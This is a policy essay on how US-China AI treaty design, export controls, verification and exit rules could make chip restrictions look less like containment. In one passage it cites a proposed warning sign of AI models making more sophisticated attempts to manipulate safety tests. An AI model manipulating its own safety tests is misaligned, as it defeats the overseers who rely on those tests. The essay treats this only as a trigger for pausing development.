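The Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention military AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Trump told NBC that he and Xi also favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

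### Can controls and talks coexist?

The Shenzhen meeting shows that a new American chip restriction need not end talks on AI safety. This weakens the argument that any further pressure would make China leave the talks, and McGuire can fairly cite it in support of his view. The November rule even closed a loophole he had complained about, which gave Chinese companies access to American chips through the cloud.

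But Xi had many reasons unrelated to AI for holding the meeting. He was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and the two governments were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side. Cancelling the meeting would have put all of this at risk, and China may have judged that the new rule was not worth that risk.

The meetings also don't show that pressure made China more cooperative. The two countries agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel in September, two months before the new rule. By then, the United States had spent much of the year relaxing its chip policy. The older controls still hurt China, but it did not need maximum pressure to start talking.

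China said it wanted to discuss AI risks and then discussed them, but this also gives only limited support to MIRI's hopeful reading of Chinese statements. A binding treaty would require China to limit what its companies build and let foreigners check that they comply, and nothing agreed in 2026 required either. The United States has not accepted such limits either, so China's refusal to offer them first is weak evidence of bad faith.

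Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who has worked on international rules against money laundering, suggests a harder test that both governments might accept. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate safety tests. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause certain kinds of development. They would not need to trust each other if the chance of detection and the consequences were enough to deter cheating.

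This would commit both countries to more than a phone line, and if either refused, that would reveal something about its intentions. Agreeing on what counts as a reportable incident would be a modest first step. But several of Wagman's signs would appear first inside secretive companies, where a rival government could not see them without some form of inspection.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

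Britain is trying to bring both powers into a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
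- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The announcement includes no trade restrictions or penalties for staying out. China would therefore have little reason to call the compact containment, but reluctant governments would also have little incentive to join. The other members could add restrictions later, but they would then face the same suspicion as any other group of suppliers.

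The G20 is a promising place to start because the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia are all members. But it normally works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. It also leaves out Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which host or plan many of the data centres that a chip embargo would affect.

Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), but Chinese officials may not see it that way. Britain is a close American ally, shares intelligence with the United States, and signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration two weeks before Burnham's announcement. His offer of help from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, could be useful to countries without their own experts in this testing, but a Chinese company would probably be reluctant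 to give the institute access to its best model.

Britain also wants international agreement before it passes an AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. This is a reasonable way to avoid driving companies abroad, but Britain would be asking other states for commitments it had not yet written into its own law.

The greater obstacle is that the compact needs both the United States and China, as Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the difficulties. If the United States refused, Britain could go ahead with a "coalition of the willing", but it would control few of the chips.

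Burnham's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, is almost exactly what Xi said in Shenzhen. Trump could probably accept the wording too. The compact would seriously test either government if it turned that principle into commitments an outsider could check, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a right for independent experts to examine a model before its release.

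## Which treaty rules would make restrictions look less like containment?

Even a government that wanted to contain a rival could sign a declaration that humans must keep control of AI. Treaty rules can offer more reassurance by requiring sacrifices that only a sincere sponsor would make, or by making it hard for a hostile sponsor to break its promises.

### Equal limits

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set the same ceiling on training for every party. Under Article IV, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any training run of more than 10²² operations, a hundredth of the ceiling. The Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company from training a fairly small model. An American government that only wanted to stay ahead would be very unlikely to agree to this, so agreeing would be strong evidence that it was sincere. The ozone and chemical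 weapons treaties also bound their sponsors, but neither gave a rival this much power over them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. Inspectors would also need better tools. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could make believable promises about powerful AI, describes unsolved technical problems with how countries could prove to each other that their AI systems follow agreed rules.

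A limit that applies equally to all states can still favour those already ahead. The MIRI draft limits further training of older models but lets their owners keep running them, so the states with the best models when the treaty is signed would keep that advantage. The draft's technical body could also approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. China could veto an exception that favoured American companies, but India could not.

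### Conduct instead of nationality

A restriction looks less like containment if it depends on what a state does, as it would under Belfield's certification rule. The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) treats a state as a non-party only for the chemicals whose limits it has not accepted (Article 4, paragraph 9). Similarly, if a state registered its chips but rejected the training limit, an AI treaty could bar it from buying large clusters while still letting it buy small numbers of chips.

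The ozone treaty also restricts trade by its own members. Under Article 4A, a party that cannot stop making a chemical by its deadline must stop exporting used and recycled stocks of it, except to have them destroyed. A comparable rule would show that an AI treaty's sponsors were willing to restrict each other.

Once a country passed the test, sponsors would have to sell it chips even if they distrusted it. They could avoid this by choosing criteria that only their rival would fail. For example, a ban on sales to countries where civilian companies must share technology with the army would not name China, but it would match the American complaint about China exactly. A finding against an American ally would be much better evidence of neutrality than neutral wording.

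### States that comply without joining

The ozone treaty's exemption for compliant non-parties became fairly routine. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions applying it to Belgium, Poland, Portugal, Tajikistan, Kenya, Colombia and several others. Most of these states belonged to the Protocol but had not yet accepted a later amendment. The parties were apparently willing to keep trading with states that followed the rules but were slow to accept them formally.

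The MIRI draft would need a similar exemption for Taiwan. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest handling Taiwan the same way under an AI treaty, but their draft's export ban has no exemption for non-parties that comply. If Taiwan received special treatment and a compliant Malaysia did not, Malaysia could reasonably call the embargo political.

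The main objection is that an exemption weakens the incentive to join. Let *e* be the chance a state thinks it has of getting chips through the exemption. The state gains *d* − *c* + *et* by complying outside the treaty and *d* − *c* + *qt* − *p* by joining, so it joins only if (*q* − *e*)*t* is greater than *p*. Suppose access is worth 100, the drawback of joining under pressure is 10, and joining offers a 60 percent chance of access. The state would then stay outside if the exemption offered more than a 50 percent chance.

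The treaty would lose a member, but the state would still accept the limits and inspections, so sponsors that mainly want to prevent dangerous AI would lose little. Sponsors could also reserve some benefits for members, such as votes on the rules or access to chipmaking machines.

### Who decides, and who hears appeals

An exemption is worth little if a rival decides who qualifies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to international bodies that already monitor whether countries meet standards on aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money-laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, publishes lists of countries that fall short and removes them when they improve. The American list of five countries at risk of diverting chips has no published process for removing a country.

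The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft would protect China from a biased American finding, but they would also let either country block a finding against itself. A party with a complaint would get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, and could appeal to the Executive Council if it was still dissatisfied. But if China complained that the United States was withholding chips, the Council could not rule against the United States without American consent.

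Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of national AI safety institutes with the authority to pause dangerous development. The institutes they listed in early 2025 were in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Without a Chinese institute, Beijing would probably see the network as a group of the United States and its partners.

A more neutral panel could include experts from many countries, and its findings could stand unless a large majority of parties rejected them. The United States might then have to sell chips to a country that its own intelligence agencies thought was cheating. Because of that risk, American consent to the rule would be some evidence that the restrictions weren't meant as containment, but it would also be hard to get.

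Even an independent panel would need outside information. The MIRI draft relies heavily on intelligence gathered by the parties, and the United States would supply much of it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no verification system removes the need for trust, because states must still trust the initial declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the dispute body. The panel would look more independent if an accused state could see the evidence and answer it, though intelligence agencies would resist showing it.

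The ozone treaty handles broken rules more gently. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* explains that any party, the treaty's secretariat or the state struggling to comply can start a procedure that aims at a friendly solution. Such a procedure would suit a government that had miscounted its AI chips, but it would probably be too slow and forgiving for one that was secretly training a dangerous model.

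### A delay before the embargo starts

In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) set the main rules to take effect in 2019 once 20 parties had ratified it. Its ban on trade with non-parties does not take effect until 2033 and requires 70 ratifications.

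Waiting for states to join before starting an embargo makes a treaty's sponsors seem more interested in gaining members than in cutting off trade. The wait also gives other governments time to negotiate better terms, as China and India did over ozone. AI is moving far too quickly for a delay of 16 years, but one or two years might be feasible. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications before the embargo starts could reassure other governments even more, because a small group of American allies could not start it by themselves.

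A delay also gives outsiders time to stockpile chips and weakens the pressure on them to decide. The loss of pressure may be modest, since many targets of sanctions concede while the penalty is still only a threat. A delay would reassure China only if Washington suspended some of its existing controls in the meantime, because otherwise nothing would change for China.

### Ending national controls when a state joins

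China would probably care most about what happened to American export controls after it joined. Under the MIRI draft, sales of AI chips between parties are presumed approved, but sales of chipmaking machines are not. The Executive Council would have to approve each transfer of machines unanimously, after judging whether the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. The United States could therefore refuse China the machines indefinitely. Article VI also doesn't require any party to repeal its national controls.

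A stronger rule would require suppliers to lift their controls by a fixed date after a state joined. The closest precedent in chemical export controls is discouraging, because the Australia Group promised in 1992 to review its controls but did not end them.

Lifting controls could also make the treaty harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower catches up in 12 months, or in only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring a follower with equal computing power also takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The scenario is illustrative, but it shows why sponsors might hesitate to supply a rival that could later leave the treaty.

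Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that parties could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working, or parties could keep important data centres in third countries. Each safeguard would reduce the danger from a state that left the treaty, but China would again depend on foreign permission to use its chips.

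Another obstacle is that a US president could restrict access without waiting for Congress. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence before any foreigner could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July 2026 with tighter safeguards. Chinese officials could expect a president to restrict chips in the same way.

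Congress could pass a law taking away the president's power to block sales to treaty members in good standing. But a later Congress could repeal it, and American courts follow a new statute over an older treaty when the two conflict, so no treaty clause can guarantee that American supplies will continue.

A treaty could instead discourage the United States from cutting off supplies. If a supplier withheld chips without good reason, the state that lost them could suspend its own limits on AI. The United States could still cut off China's chips, but it would lose the limits on Chinese AI that it had joined the treaty to get. The ozone treaty has a milder version of this rule, which protects developing countries from non-compliance proceedings for a time if promised aid falls short.

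This remedy is also dangerous, because China could use a minor dispute over deliveries as an excuse to resume training. An independent panel would have to confirm the breach before China could do so. *Demonstrating Restraint* also warns that adversaries might find it easier to coerce the United States into commitments about its use of powerful AI if it could make those commitments believable. American negotiators would therefore want the remedy to cover only a few clearly defined promises.

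### Money and other help

Offering a rival a generous side payment to join would be some evidence that the restrictions aren't meant to contain it, since a state seeking containment would have little reason to pay. China needs cash less than it did when it joined the ozone treaty, and would probably value memory chips or chipmaking machines more. Malaysia might want compensation for lost Chinese business, or help meeting the treaty's standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* argues that such help could give more countries access to advanced AI, especially if future rules limit access for countries with weak regulation.

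Aid that arrives early is more convincing than a promise of future aid, because sponsors can stop paying, while chips already delivered keep working for years. But sponsors also lose more if a state leaves after early delivery, so they might deliver chips in stages as inspectors confirm compliance.

### Review, relaxation and exit

Containment has no natural end, so an end date can be reassuring. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies when states should raise the limit on AI training (relaxation conditions) or end the agreement (termination conditions). None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed had specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

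Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on these by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

Some conditions for raising the limit would be easy to manipulate. If the parties agreed to raise it after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. If they waited for a global AI project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out. A fixed date is much easier to verify, but AI companies could spend the last months before it preparing to race.

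A suspicious state would want the embargo to end when the limits do. Otherwise the sponsors could lift the limits on their own companies and still deny chips to outsiders, which would be very hard to distinguish from containment.

Gan's model suggests that five years is too long to wait for the first serious review. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so the time a secret project would need to catch up could fall from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than at least one country gains from cooperating. Joint safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. The first review under the MIRI draft would come after 36 months.

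These dates depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production, which would delay these dates but leave fewer chips for states that joined the treaty to get them. Frequent reviews would be a simpler precaution. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to review training limits at least once a year, or even every couple of months.

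Withdrawal rules also involve a trade-off. Finke would let a party withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He imagines a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, that obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, roughly 70% of which require more than four months' notice.

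A short notice period for withdrawal makes joining safer, because a state is less likely to be stuck in the treaty while others race ahead. But it also gives the remaining parties less warning. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, so requiring four instead would give them eight months less. In Gan's example, a follower would need less than eight months to catch up after two years.

Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over later withdrawals from nuclear agreements. The naval treaty is weak support, since it allowed a party to end it with two years' notice, and Japan did so. A treaty without an exit would also frighten the states that most suspected containment, because they would give up the right to leave before they knew whether the sponsors would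 keep their promises.

### Safety or security in trade law

Like the ozone bans, a chip embargo might need a defence under world trade rules. Its sponsors could rely on the general exceptions, often called the environmental exceptions, or on the security exception. Their choice would affect both whether the embargo was legal and how it looked.

A general exception in Article XX of the GATT trade agreement permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, which could cover restrictions on dangerous AI. But a government may not use it to discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions or to disguise a restriction on trade. In a dispute over shrimp and sea turtles, the United States lost in 1998 partly because it required other countries to copy its conservation programme. It won in 2001 after agreeing to accept programmes that worked about as well.

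Using this exception would signal that the sponsors objected to a dangerous activity, wherever it took place. They would have to show why the embargo was necessary and why they treated similar countries differently. A ban on ordinary smartphone processors would probably be hard to defend. Exempting states that follow the treaty's rules without joining would greatly strengthen their case.

The security exception, in Article XXI, requires less explanation. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in circumstances that include trade directly or indirectly supplying a military establishment, and war or another "emergency in international relations" (quoted in Jean Monnet Program, *Security Exceptions*, 2025). Sponsors using this exception against China would be treating it as a military threat or the other side in an emergency, which is close to what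 Beijing already suspects.

Governments disagree about who may judge a security claim. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* explains that the United States thinks only the government using the exception may judge whether it applies. Most other WTO members, and every panel that has considered the question, disagree. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, a panel ruled in 2019 that it could review Russia's use of the exception to restrict Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a legal commentary, notes that the panel still found no breach.

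The United States did worse in its own cases. *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) reports that panels ruled against American metal tariffs in disputes brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The United States then appealed to a WTO body that had no members left to hear the case. If China won a ruling over chips, it might have no way to enforce it.

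A third route, a binding UN Security Council resolution, would avoid much of this problem. It could authorise the embargo because the security exception also covers action that a member takes to fulfil its duties under the UN Charter. China could veto the resolution, so the embargo could hardly begin as containment of China. But the resolution could pass only if China already supported the treaty or chose not to block the resolution.

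Sponsors could also say in the treaty's preamble that they prefer to use the general exceptions over the security exception, but that would commit them to little. They would be more convincing if they gave up the right to use the security exception against a party that inspectors had found compliant. The United States has long refused to let others judge its security claims, so it would be giving up something it values.

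### Costly rules and cheap ones

Adding more friendly clauses may do little to change a suspicious government's mind. If a sincere sponsor is only 1.2 times as likely as a hostile one to offer a particular clause, then in the earlier example that clause would raise the government's estimate of the chance that the sponsor's aim is enforcement from 20 to 23 percent. Five such clauses would raise it to 38 percent if each were separate evidence. But a hostile sponsor willing to make one such minor concession would probably make all five, so together they might raise the estimate little more than one would. Real limits and inspections for American companies would raise it to 60 percent by themselves.

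Most of these rules have a version that is mostly wording and a version that a hostile sponsor would want to avoid.

| Rule | Mostly wording | Costly enough to be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | Voluntary pledges, or limits that exempt military projects | Foreign inspectors who can stop an American training run |
| Conduct-based trigger | Neutral criteria that only China fails | Criteria that the sponsors have already enforced against an ally |
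| Compliant non-party exemption | Sponsors decide each case | An independent finding restores trade automatically |
| Independent findings and appeals | Advice that a great power can veto | Rulings that the United States cannot block |
| Delay | American controls continue meanwhile | Washington suspends some controls meanwhile |
| Lifting national controls | A presumption of approval | A repeal law, and release from limits if supplies stop |
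| Side payments | Promises of future help | Money or chips delivered early |
| Expiry and review | Conferences that only discuss the treaty | The embargo ends unless parties renew it |

### Three cases

A treaty could combine several of these rules:

1. All parties accept the same training limit and inspections, including for military projects.
2. Parties sell AI chips only to states that an independent panel has certified as compliant. A state can be certified without joining.
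3. The panel's findings stand unless three-quarters of the parties reject them.
4. The embargo starts one year after 70 states have joined.
5. Suppliers lift their own controls on AI chips within 90 days of certification. They lift controls on chipmaking machines only for parties, after three years of compliance.
6. If a supplier still withholds chips after the panel rules against it, the state that lost them may suspend its training limit.
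7. The parties review the limits and the embargo every year. Both expire together after five years unless the parties renew them.

If China stayed outside the treaty, little would change at first, because the American controls would still apply. But China could end the controls on chips by accepting the treaty's limits and inspections without joining. It could then present the limits as its own policy, much as it did with carbon pricing, so complying would look less like surrender. It would still have a reason to join, because only parties could buy chipmaking machines and vote on the rules.

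China might doubt that Washington would ever deliver the machines, since the three-year wait would use up most of the treaty's first term. China's right to suspend its limits would make the promise of chips more believable. If China refused even these terms, that would suggest that it objected to the limits or inspections themselves and that fear of containment was not the main obstacle.

**Malaysia complies but stays outside.** Malaysia trains no frontier models, so the training limit would have little effect on it. Its main duties would be to register large chip clusters, check re-exports and let inspectors see how customers used the chips. Malaysia already has permits for re-exports, but it would probably have to do more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that what a treaty's inspectors need from hardware controls differs substantially from what a domestic regulator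 needs.

Once the panel certified Malaysia, Malaysian companies could buy chips on the same terms as American companies operating there. They could keep Chinese customers whose work stayed within the limits. If one company smuggled chips, the panel could penalise that company without cutting off the country, as long as the government had investigated properly. The sponsors would lose some of their power to make Malaysia join, but they would already have most of what they wanted from it.

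Suppose inspectors find evidence that a party has secretly trained a model above the limit. The party would have five days to explain, as in the MIRI draft, and the panel could rule within a month. If the panel confirmed the breach, suppliers would stop selling the party chips until inspectors had secured the model and checked the party's data centres. Speed matters because, in Gan's example, after two years a cheat could catch up with a paused leader in less than six months.

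This penalty would work much better against most countries than against the United States. Punishing American chip designers would require Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to stop supplying Nvidia and its competitors, and these American partners might well refuse. China would probably put more trust in a right to resume its own training if the panel finds that the United States has cheated. The clauses above grant that right only when a supplier withholds chips, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for a broader one.
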